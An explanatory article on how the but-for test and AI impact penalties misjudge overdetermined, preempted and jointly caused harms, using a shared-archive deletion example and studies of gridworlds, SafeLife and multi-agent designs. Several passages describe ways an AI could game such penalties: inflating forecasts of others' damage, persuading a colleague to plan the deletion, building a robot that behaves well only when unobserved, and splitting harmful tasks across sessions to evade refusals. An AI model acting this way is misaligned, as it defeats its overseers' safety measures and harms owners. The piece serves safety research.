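# Overdetermined, preempted and jointly caused outcomes involving an AI and other agents

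## Three kinds of case and the test that misjudges them

When several agents are involved in one outcome, it can be hard to say how much any one of them contributed. Philosophers and lawyers distinguish three patterns. An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes are at work and each would have been enough alone, as when two people each give the same man a lethal dose of poison. It has a preempted cause when a backup would have produced it if another cause had not done so first. Contributions are jointly necessary when they produce the outcome only together, as when two people each give the man half a lethal dose. All three patterns can arise when one of the agents is an AI system, and they matter in practice now that AI agents share files, accounts and code with people and with each other.

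The usual test of whether an agent's act caused an outcome is the but-for test, which counts the act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The idea is older than its legal name. In 1748 David Hume defined a cause partly by the condition that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", and in 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a full theory on the idea that a cause makes a difference. Much of the test's appeal is that people who want to explain a bad result, or hold someone to account for it, usually want to know whether it would have happened anyway.

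Engineers who study AI agents use a quantitative version of the same idea. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a 2026 survey, describes methods that delete or neutralise one event in an agent's run, re-run everything after it, and credit the event with the difference in how well the task came out.

### One archive, three ways to lose it

Suppose an AI agent and a human colleague can each delete a shared archive, and its owners would count its deletion as a loss of 100. An agent's but-for score is the loss that occurred minus the loss that would have occurred if that agent alone had done nothing. If the AI deletes the archive and nobody else would have touched it, the AI scores 100, and few people would dispute that score.

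The three kinds of case also involve the colleague. In the overdetermined case, both delete the archive at the same moment. In the preempted case, the AI deletes it at step 3, and the colleague would otherwise have deleted it at step 5. In the joint case, the storage system deletes the archive only after both have approved, and both approve.

| Case | AI's but-for score | Colleague's but-for score | Sum of scores | Actual loss |
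|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Preempted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Joint | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The archive is lost in all three cases, but the two agents' individual scores add up to 0 in the overdetermined and preempted cases and to twice the loss in the joint case. This discrepancy comes from removing agents one at a time. If neither agent had acted, the archive would have survived in every case, so the pair together scores 100 each time. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, turns the discrepancy into an index. It takes the harm that removing all the agents would avert, subtracts the sum of what removing each one alone would avert, and divides the result by the first quantity. The index is 1 in the overdetermined and preempted cases and −1 in the joint case. It shows that single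 removals mislead, and in which direction, without assigning any of the harm to either agent.

The zeros and the 200 are different kinds of mistake. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the test can be trusted when it identifies a contributor, but that it identifies too few. In the joint case, both approvals were causes of the loss, and the test gives the correct yes-or-no answer for each. The mistake arises only when someone reads the scores as amounts and adds them.

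It is not settled whether the zeros in the overdetermined case are mistakes. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests for a theory of causation because they do not elicit clear judgements, while Dyrkolbotn takes it as plain that both poisoners caused the death. The archive case seems to support Dyrkolbotn's view, because if neither deletion caused the loss, the loss had no cause, even though two agents ran a delete command on the archive and it vanished. Lewis also held that overdetermination of this kind is fairly rare. That may be true of assassins, but it is less obviously true of software, since an operator can send the same instruction to many copies of one model.

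People agree more about the preempted case, and their agreement counts against the test. Most would say that the AI destroyed the archive and that the colleague, whatever the colleague was about to do, did not, yet the test scores both 0. In the stock example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test, as Billy's does.

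The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of preemption. In early preemption, something stops the backup before the main process has finished, as when a second assassin lowers the gun on seeing the first one pull the trigger. In late preemption, the backup fails only because the outcome has already happened. The archive case is late preemption because the colleague arrives at step 5 and finds nothing left to delete. If the colleague had noticed at step 2 that the AI had queued the deletion, and had therefore dropped the plan, it would have been early preemption. The but-for scores are 0 and 0 in both versions, but philosophers have found it much harder to repair the test for late preemption.

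There are three problems with replying that the AI did make a difference because a loss at step 3 is a different event from a loss at step 5. Lewis considered this reply and declined to rely on it. If every change in the timing or manner of an event makes it a new event, far too many things become causes. For example, a poison may kill more slowly on a full stomach, so the victim's dinner would count as a cause of death. The reply also gives the AI the wrong size of score, since it could count only the loss of two steps' use of the archive, when the owners lost the archive itself. And the reply fails when both agents delete the archive at the same moment, because without the AI the archive would still have disappeared just when it did.

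### The three cases as structural causal models

A structural causal model makes these comparisons exact. It consists of variables and equations that define how each variable depends on others. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the values of the rest, the endogenous variables. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. If either alone would start the fire, the fire variable is the maximum of the other two. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the fire variable is the minimum.

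The archive works the same way. Let A be 1 if the AI deletes or approves and 0 if not, let C be the same for the colleague, and let L be 1 if the archive is lost and 0 if not. The overdetermined case is an OR, L = max(A, C), and the joint case is an AND, L = min(A, C).

The preempted case needs an order in time, and the OR model leaves that out. It requires two more variables. Let X be 1 if the AI's command is the one that removes the archive, let Y be 1 if the colleague's is, and read C = 1 as the colleague being set to delete at step 5. Then:

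- X = A
- Y = C × (1 − X)
- L = max(X, Y)

The middle equation represents the timing by letting the colleague's command remove the archive only if the AI's command has not already done so. When A and C are both 1, the equations give X = 1, Y = 0 and L = 1.

To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we perform an intervention. We replace that variable's equation with a fixed value, leave every other equation alone, and solve again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it sets the flame directly. This changes how the meat cooks, but the gas knob stays where it was. An intervention on a variable can affect the things that depend on it, but not the things it normally depends on.

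In the preempted case, setting A to 0 makes X 0, which makes Y 1. L is still 1 because the colleague deletes the archive at step 5. This solution is the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the AI had held off. The but-for score is 100 times the difference between the actual L and the counterfactual L. The table gives L for each model under each removal.

| Case | L as things were | AI's act removed | Colleague's act removed | Both removed |
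|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preempted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overdetermined and preempted rows are identical. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the test fails in both cases because intervening on any single candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged. Two simultaneous deletions differ from one deletion and one late arrival only in X and Y, not in L. Halpern draws a general rule from the rock-throwing story: a model can single out the preempting cause only if it contains some variable whose value depends on which cause produced the outcome. In a murder trial, that might be the side on which the bullet entered. For the archive, it would be the deletion log with its timestamps, and an investigator without a log cannot tell the two cases apart this way.

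Three features of interventions matter for how far anyone should trust the scores.

Interventions rule out reasoning backwards from an act to its causes. Suppose the AI and the colleague both acted on the same clean-up request. An intervention changes the AI's act but leaves the request in place, so the colleague still deletes the archive and the AI scores 0. If we instead reasoned that the AI would have held back only if there had been no request, then the colleague would not have deleted the archive either, and the AI would score 100. Lewis ruled out such backtracking because it would wrongly make two effects of a common cause count as causes of each other.

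They do, however, let later agents respond to the change. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines but-for causes for several agents acting in sequence and finds the definition inadequate there, partly because removing an early action changes the conditions under which later agents decide. At step 5, for example, the colleague would have opened a full folder instead of an empty one without the AI's deletion.

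The last is that an intervention has to replace the act with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can change whether the act passes the but-for test. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, her act passes, since Jane's half dose would not have killed him. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, neither act passes, because two halves still kill. The archive scores compare deleting the files with doing nothing. An AI that would otherwise have moved the files to another disk, or corrupted them, would need a different comparison.

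The choice of variables matters as much. If an administrator switched off the backups a month earlier, that was also necessary for the loss, but a model with no variable for backups cannot count it as a cause. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a merit of the method, because he thinks many disputes about what caused an event are really about which model fits the facts.

### Cause, blame and penalty

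People use the but-for test to answer three questions at once: what the AI caused, what it should be blamed for, and what it should be penalised for so that it acts well. The answer to one may not answer the others.

Asking what the AI caused is asking about a particular past event. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) follows the legal scholar Richard Wright in separating this question from responsibility for the outcome. Wright objected that inquiries which mix the two let subjective judgements into what should be a factual question. As measures of what each agent caused, the zeros in the preempted case are wrong for the AI and right for the colleague. The two figures of 100 in the joint case are not a problem, because two acts can both cause a loss without making it twice as large.

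Blame depends on more than causation. In Halpern's example, a doctor's treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor did not know about. The treatment caused the death, but perhaps the doctor should not be blamed for it. Legal arguments often depend on what the doctor ought to have known. An agent can also do wrong without causing the harm. In the archive case, a colleague who set out to destroy the archive against orders at step 5 has done something wrong, but caused no part of the loss because the archive was already gone. Sardianos and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, between what happened, what caused it and who is answerable, and they find that current practice with groups of AI agents conflates all three.

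A penalty is meant to change what the AI does, so we should judge it by the behaviour it produces. In the joint case, a charge of 100 to each agent gives each a full reason to refuse approval, which is what the owners want, even though a total of 200 would be absurd as a bill for damages. In the preempted case, a charge of 0 is accurate in a narrow sense, because the AI could not have saved the archive by holding off if the colleague was certain to delete it at step 5. But the AI acts on a forecast of the colleague's behaviour, which may be wrong, and two steps might have been long enough for somebody to copy the archive or talk the colleague out of deleting it.

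A low-impact AI is designed to receive less reward the more it changes the world. The simpler rule of penalising any departure from the starting state would give it a reason to block changes made by nature or by other agents, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out, so designers adopted a counterfactual comparison. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the outcome with a world in which the AI did nothing or was never switched on. Changes that the AI did not cause happen in both worlds and so go unpenalised, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). But if the colleague would have deleted the archive anyway, it is deleted in both worlds, and the AI's own deletion goes unpenalised too.

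## Impact penalties when another agent would have done the same damage

An impact penalty needs a world to compare the actual one with, and a way to measure the distance between the two. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues gave it, an AI receives at each step

reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the AI's action, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation of s from s′, and β is a weight that the designers choose. The weight leaves room for damage that a task requires. A robot that makes omelettes should go on breaking eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. It should still walk around a vase in its path, because walking through the vase saves only a little time.

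Designers have mostly chosen among three baselines:

- The starting state baseline is the world as it stood when the AI began work.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would stand now if the AI had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would stand now if the AI had done nothing in the last step only.

The basic stepwise baseline misses delayed damage. If an AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step, and by the time it falls off and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers therefore add rollouts, in which a model simulates both the actual world and the baseline world forward with the AI doing nothing, and the penalty counts the differences between them along the way.

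The deviation d also has several versions. The simplest measures how hard it would be to get from the actual state to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world. Attainable utility averages how much the AI's best achievable score has changed on each of a set of reward functions. Deleting an archive makes every state that contains the archive unreachable and changes the AI's prospects on any task that needs the files, so both measures register the loss. Whether the AI is penalized for that loss when another agent would have caused it depends on the baseline.

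### The archive under each baseline

If the loss of the archive still counts as 100, the deviation is 100 at any step where the archive exists in the baseline world but not in the actual world, and 0 where it exists in neither. The calculation also needs an assumption about the colleague, who counts as part of the environment. The model of what would have happened without the AI predicts the colleague's next move just as it predicts the movement of a conveyor belt.

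In the preempted case, the AI deletes the archive at step 3 and the colleague would have deleted it at step 5. Krakovna and colleagues give step k of a rollout the weight (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is a discount slightly below 1 and k starts at 0, so that all the weights add up to 1. Take γ to be 0.99. In the rollout from the actual world, the archive is missing throughout. In the rollout from the baseline world, it survives steps 3 and 4 and disappears at step 5. The rollouts differ for two steps, which gives

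(1 − 0.99) × (1 + 0.99) = 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

and the AI pays about 2 out of 100. If nobody else would have touched the archive, the rollouts differ for ever, the weights add up to 1, and the AI pays 100. With a colleague n steps behind, the fraction is 1 − 0.99^n. Ten steps bring the charge to about 10, and the colleague has to be 69 steps behind before it reaches 50.

The starting state and inaction baselines produce a new penalty at every step and need no rollout. The table weights these penalties in the same way, counting from step 3, so that all three are on one scale.

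| Baseline | Both delete at step 3 | AI deletes at step 3, colleague would at step 5 | AI deletes, nobody else would | AI does nothing, colleague deletes at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Inaction since the start | 0 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

Under the starting state baseline, the AI receives a penalty of 98 for a deletion it had no part in. It can avoid the penalty by stopping the colleague, for instance by locking the folder or revoking the colleague's access. Researchers call this behaviour interference, and it is unwelcome whenever the colleague had good reason to clear out the archive.

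The starting state baseline discourages the AI's own deletion no more than the other two baselines do, even though it never gives a penalty of zero. In the preempted case, the AI's penalty is 98 if it stands by and 100 if it deletes, so deleting adds 2. In the overdetermined case, the colleague also deletes at step 3, so the penalty is 100 whether or not the AI deletes. The other two baselines give the same differences, 2 and 0, as long as the AI cannot stop the colleague. The choice of baseline then changes only the penalty the AI receives for the colleague's deletion.

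Increasing the weight β does not fix this. Suppose that freeing the disk space earns the AI a task reward of 10. With β at 1, the penalty deters an AI that is alone with the archive but not one with a colleague two steps behind. Deterring the second AI takes a β slightly above 5, which also multiplies the penalty for every other side effect by about five. No weight deters the simultaneous deletion, because the penalty stays at 0 whatever the weight. If the colleague is another AI under the same penalty, each one's deletion reduces or removes the other's penalty, which is a problem for penalties applied to several agents at once.

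### Sushi, vases and the Game of Life

The inaction baselines became popular because they removed interference in experiments. Krakovna and colleagues tested all three on gridworlds, which are small games on a board of squares. In the sushi game, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. It is supposed to leave the dish alone.

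In the vase game, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The agent should then stay put. An agent that offsets instead collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase breaks in the baseline world.

The researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and deviation measure. For each combination they tried eight values of the weight β and kept the best, so a poor choice of β probably doesn't explain the failures. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

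| Baseline | Sushi game | Vase game |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent removed the dish under relative reachability and attainable utility (score 0) | Vase stayed safe |
| Inaction since the start | Dish left alone | Agent put the vase back under most measures |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Dish left alone | Vase stayed safe |

One exception was the simplest measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, which did not cause interference even with the starting state baseline. The belt had already made the starting state unreachable, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did and could not affect its choices. The same is true for the AI in the archive case when both delete at once. Another exception was in the vase game, where versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and left the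 agent with nothing to offset.

The vase game resembles the preempted case. The belt would have broken the vase if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline does not penalize the agent for a broken vase. Under the same baseline, an AI that talked the colleague out of deleting the archive could later delete it without penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, it would receive the full penalty of 100, because the comparison starts from the previous step, when the archive was safe.

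In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) ran a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Their agents earned points for creating or removing patterns of living cells, and some levels contained spawners, which keep producing new cells at random. The penalty used a starting state baseline and subtracted a fixed amount for each cell that differed from its original condition, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. Each agent then played 100 levels ten times.

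On the levels with spawners where the task was to remove patterns, agents trained without a penalty scored 0.09 for disturbing the spawners' patterns. The scale runs up to 1, the greatest possible disturbance, and the score is about 0.09 even when no agent touches the patterns. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the disturbance score rose to 0.91 because the agents destroyed newly generated patterns to bring the board closer to its original condition. At a weight of 1.5 it fell to 0.11, but the agents had almost stopped working and their task score was 0.01. When the task was to create patterns, a weight of 0.5 left the disturbance score at 0.09, so the harm depended on the task as well as the penalty. These results involve spawners rather than colleagues, and the first version of SafeLife had no levels with several agents. But a penalty that rewards an agent for undoing whatever a spawner produces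 would also reward it for undoing a colleague's work.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines an incentive to interfere. An agent has one if, when the task reward is removed and only the reward or penalty for side effects remains, some course of action beats the default course, such as doing nothing. The paper's method rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, but only tasks that would have been possible by default. The paper proves that this restriction removes the incentive in deterministic environments. In its version of the sushi game, agents that computed the reward exactly interfered once per episode without the restriction and never with it. Agents that estimated the reward with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the restriction and 0.05 times with it. In the archive case,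 if the colleague is going to delete the files, the restriction excludes every future task that needs them, so again the AI loses nothing by deleting them too.

### When a zero penalty is right

The defence of these zero penalties is that the AI changed nothing. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that bad outcomes of a default course of action are not the agent's side effects, because the agent does not cause them. In the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna, posting as Vika, writes that if the designers never deploy an agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

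That argument is convincing when the AI stands aside, both when the person eats the sushi and when a colleague deletes an archive. But the penalty is also zero when the AI runs the deletion command itself, and the argument does not cover that case. Even if an AI is not responsible for an outcome it leaves to others, it can be responsible for producing the same outcome itself. The reply therefore fails as an account of what the AI caused.

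It works better as a rule for guiding the AI's behaviour. Suppose a scheduled job is certain to erase the archive at step 3, the owners want that, and nobody could use the files in the meantime. Holding back would save nothing, and a penalty of 100 would only make the AI avoid useful work such as tidying the same folder. A penalty of zero is right here because it matches what the AI could have saved.

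The penalty is too small if the AI's model treats the colleague's deletion as certain when it isn't. Suppose the colleague has a 90% chance of going ahead at step 5. The owners lose 2 from the AI's deletion if the colleague would have gone ahead and 100 if not, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100, or about 12. The AI's penalty is only 2, about a sixth of what it should be. If the colleague's chance of going ahead is 50%, the expected loss is 51 and the penalty is still 2.

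Averaging over what the colleague might do would make the penalty match the expected loss. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, recommended comparing probabilities in this way rather than using a single imagined course of events, but knew of no method for doing so. Krakovna and colleagues had a reservation about averaging. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and leave the vase alone in the other 90%, so the baseline has to match what this particular person was about to do. Replaying the same random numbers reveals this in a simulation, but they could not say how to find it out elsewhere.

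In the preempted case, nobody can check the forecast afterwards. Once the AI has deleted the archive at step 3, the colleague has nothing left to delete at step 5, so no log will show whether the colleague would have gone through with it, and a wrong forecast goes uncorrected. This problem did not arise in the 2018 gridworlds because the researchers gave their agents a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

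Forecasts can also be wrong in the AI's favor. The more certain it is that others will destroy something, the smaller its penalty for destroying it. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) assume in a footnote that the agent does not tamper with its model of the world in order to cheat. That is a large assumption if the training that rewards the AI also shapes its forecasts, because overstating the damage other agents will do would then earn more reward than predicting it accurately.

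An AI can also lead another agent to plan the same damage, which may reduce the AI's own penalty. Suppose that at step 1 the AI messages the colleague to say that the archive is obsolete, the colleague decides to delete it at step 5, and the AI deletes it at step 3. In the inaction baseline, the AI never sends the message, so the archive survives and the AI receives the full penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty depends on whether the rollouts predict the colleague's reaction. If they do, the AI is penalized 96 for the message and 2 for the deletion; otherwise, it is penalized only 2, for the deletion.

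Even a correct prediction leaves a gap, because the stepwise penalty applies when the AI takes the action that will lead to the harm. Vika's example is a car that accelerates towards a junction where a pedestrian is crossing on a red light. The AI is penalized for the expected collision when it accelerates. From then on the collision is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking would probably bring one. The AI's own earlier act has replaced the colleague as the backup cause. Vika therefore preferred the inaction baseline, together with task rewards that continue for as long as the task stays done, so that the agent has no reason to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues objected that such rewards give the agent a new reason to avoid being switched off.

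The penalty can disappear even if the AI's inaction would have led to different damage. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car on a winding road will crash if its AI does nothing, so the AI gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Likewise, an AI that expects a colleague to wipe a whole disk can scramble any file on it with almost no penalty.

### Newer penalties and tests for AI agents

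The basic design is still in use. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes work on side effects as penalising departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline for a new kind of agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, measuring each action against a cautious one such as doing nothing.

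Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extended attainable utility to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The penalty compares the agent's beliefs before and after a step, on the assumption that the world would have stayed the same if the agent had done nothing. This assumption causes few problems in Nayebi's game because the game contains only the agent and a human who can switch it off. In the archive case, the penalty would count a colleague's deletion in the same step against the AI, as the starting state baseline does.

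Other recent work evaluates what the agent did without comparing it with an imagined world. *RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents with penalties for violations that a program can check. It penalises actions but never omissions, so an agent has no reason to stop another agent from doing damage. The penalties must be combined with a task reward, because agents trained on a penalty alone learned to do nothing useful and failed the task in every training run.

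Evaluations have moved the same way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives agents 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes the user has authorised, and a program flags every successful change the agent makes outside that list. Across eleven models of the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 generation, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal contained at least one unauthorised change.

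A test of this kind has no trouble with overdetermined or preempted outcomes. If the AI deletes the archive without permission, the deletion counts against it regardless of what the colleague would have done, and the colleague's own deletion never does. But somebody has to write the list, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Three annotators reached a majority verdict on 78 disputed changes and agreed with the program on 72 of them, but they reached no majority on some others. The test also measures disobedience rather than damage, so it passes an authorised deletion that ruins the owners. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) adds that such evaluations treat reading a file as a wasted step at worst, although reading can prevent an agent from making changes it needs to make later.

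Timing still matters in one respect, because the program ignores changes that fail. If an AI tries to delete the archive at step 5, after the colleague has already deleted it, the program records nothing against the AI. This is correct about what the AI caused, but an owner deciding whether to trust it with the next archive would want to know about the attempt.

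## Impact penalties when the damage takes several agents

When the damage takes two agents, the AI's penalty depends on what the model predicts the other agent will do. In the joint case, deleting the archive requires approval from both the AI and a colleague. The AI's approval incurs no penalty if the model predicts that the colleague will refuse, and the full penalty of 100 if it predicts that the colleague will approve. If the colleague approves with probability p, the expected penalty is 100 × p.

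With some baselines, the penalty never corrects for a wrong prediction. Suppose the AI approves at step 3, expecting its colleague to refuse, but the colleague approves at step 5 and the archive is lost. The inaction baseline leads to a penalty at step 5, because the archive would still exist if the AI had never approved. The stepwise baseline adds no penalty at either step. At step 3, its rollouts predict that the archive will survive whether or not the AI approves, and at step 5 the AI does nothing, which is also the baseline action.

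### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately assumed that the other agent is off. They wanted a low-impact AI to be able to do something big, such as aim a laser at an asteroid on course for Earth. Saving the planet is a large impact, so a strong penalty would make the AI refuse. Lowering the penalty weight until the AI acts seemed unsafe to them, because the AI might go straight from doing nothing to being dangerous. They could also exempt the AI's message from the penalty, but then nothing would limit the message's contents.

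Their design divides the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob:

1. A signal switches each AI on. It passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, so there is a tiny chance that either AI stays off.
2. Alice's task is to output the correct x-coordinate for the laser, and Bob's is to output the correct y-coordinate.
3. Alice's score counts only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the y-coordinate is wrong and the laser misses, so a correct x-coordinate changes nothing important. Alice earns the task reward without a penalty.
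4. Bob's score counts only the worlds in which Alice is off, so Bob outputs the correct y-coordinate.
5. Both AIs are almost certainly on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

Nobody has to deceive either AI. Alice can be nearly certain that Bob is on, because the worlds in which Bob is on don't affect Alice's score.

Armstrong and Levinstein presented this as a feature because the penalty still covers whatever one AI could do alone. If Alice escaped and began to reshape the world, her impact would be large even if Bob were off. Only effects that need both AIs avoid the penalty, and the designers have chosen a joint effect that they want.

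However, the penalty is also 0 for every other effect that needs both AIs, including harmful ones. If Alice and Bob must both approve deleting the archive, each can approve on the assumption that the other is off. Each gets a penalty of 0, and the owners lose the archive. Vanessa Kosoy raised a different worry in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" x-coordinate might affect the world in a way nobody intended. Kosoy added that designers who already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid could give the problem to a safe system that only does mathematics.

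Safety checks that test agents one at a time also assume that the others are off. Spera (2026, *Safety is Non-Compositional*) proved that such checks can pass two agents that are unsafe together. The proof needs only three capabilities. One agent has the first, the other has the second, and together they produce a forbidden third. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked for such pairs among skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. A skill that reads files and one that sends data over the network can each be harmless alone but leak private files together. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of 211,575 pairs whose members had each passed alone. Human auditors upheld only about 18% of the flags, which suggests that the true share of unsafe pairs is nearer 4%.

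### A robot that behaves differently when the other AI is on

The asteroid design works only if neither AI can observe the other. If Alice and Bob are robots that move around, each will see that the other is on but must still act as if it were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expected the robots' behaviour to become undefined in this case. They considered having each AI instead write the program for a robot that would go out and aim the laser.

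Armstrong found a serious flaw in this idea. Alice could build a robot that outputs the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The robot is harmless in every world that counts towards Alice's score, so Alice receives no penalty. In the actual world Bob is on, and nothing in the score limits what the robot does. The paper gives the extreme example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. This rule counts as low impact conditional on the other AI being off.

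In *Presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to fix this by allowing the robot to respond only to events whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. Seeing a second robot aim the laser fails that test, so the robot could not respond to it. The asteroid's impact passes, because in this version the laser reduces the odds of a strike only about tenfold.

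A commenter pointed out that the robot could build another machine from a fixed piece of code that contained the forbidden condition. Armstrong replied that the limit would still apply to the machine's effects, but conceded that a hundredfold increase in the probability of nuclear war would not be safe. Armstrong then suggested lowering the limit to 2 and exempting the deflection of the asteroid. But designers could give a single AI the same exemption, so it is unclear what the second AI adds. Armstrong ends the post unsure whether the idea is sound.

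### When every agent pays the full penalty

Assuming that all the other agents are switched on can produce the opposite error. Suppose the storage system requires ten approvals and ten agents give them. Any one agent could have saved the archive by refusing, so each receives a penalty of 100. These add up to 1,000 for a loss of 100.

Penalizing each agent for the whole harm makes the agents too cautious if each receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the deletion frees disk space worth 200, and the ten agents share this equally as a reward of 20 each. The owners would gain from the deletion, but every agent refuses because its reward of 20 is less than its penalty of 100. No agent would approve unless the disk space were worth more than 1,000. If each agent's reward counted the full 200, all ten would approve, and they would still refuse any deletion worth less than 100.

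The full penalty gives an agent the right incentive when it decides whether preventing the loss is worth the cost. If one agent can check the archive and refuse at a cost of 15, the owners want it to do so. The full penalty of 100 gives it enough reason, but a one-tenth share of 10 does not. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, give the example of a collision between two cars that either driver could have avoided by staying at home. The drivers have the right incentives if each pays for all the damage to both cars. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out a related proof by the economist Bengt Holmström that no way of dividing a team's whole output among its members gives all of them the right incentive to work.

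Ten agents that each face a penalty of 100 might all run the same check, spending 150 in total when one check for 15 would be enough. This is less likely if they can see each other's decisions, because once one agent has refused, the archive is safe and the others face no penalty for approving.

Cooter and Porat also propose a way to keep the incentive without the enormous total. Suppose five factories together discharge 600 units of pollution into a river, and a regulator sets a target of 500. Each factory is liable for the entire excess of 100, whichever factory caused it. The factories then have reason to cut pollution to 500, where they owe nothing. The method requires a fairly small number of polluters and a regulator who can measure the total harm and calculate the best level. Calculating that level would be hard for the designers of an impact penalty, who often use one because they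 cannot specify in advance which changes are acceptable.

### Small contributions that add up

One more approval can reduce the total penalty from 1,000 to zero. If ten approvals are enough and eleven agents approve, no single refusal would save the archive, so no agent is penalized. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) discusses three people who push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. Under but-for liability, each person has reason to be careful if the others are. But if everyone is careless, nobody can reduce their own liability by stopping alone. Lando and Schweizer find that this second outcome can arise only when the contributions overlap in this way, and not when every contribution is necessary.

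Harm can also escape the penalty when designers exempt small changes. Suppose ten AIs each write temporary files that take up 12% of the free space on a disk, and the system deletes an archive when the disk is full. If the penalty exempts any change below 20%, none of the AIs is penalized, although together their files need 120% of the free space. Even without the exemption, none would be penalized for the loss of the archive, because any nine of them would still have filled the disk.

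Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but called this a patch. The patch might stop one AI from deliberately building on another's work, but it would not help with the disk, since an AI that ignores the other nine cannot tell that the space is running out.

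Kinds of help that may each be acceptable alone can also combine to make a harmful project feasible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of an AI that explains a system's architecture, interprets its logs and adapts code for it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite an experiment in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks presented whole, but only about 6% to 17% when the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and sent them to separate sessions.

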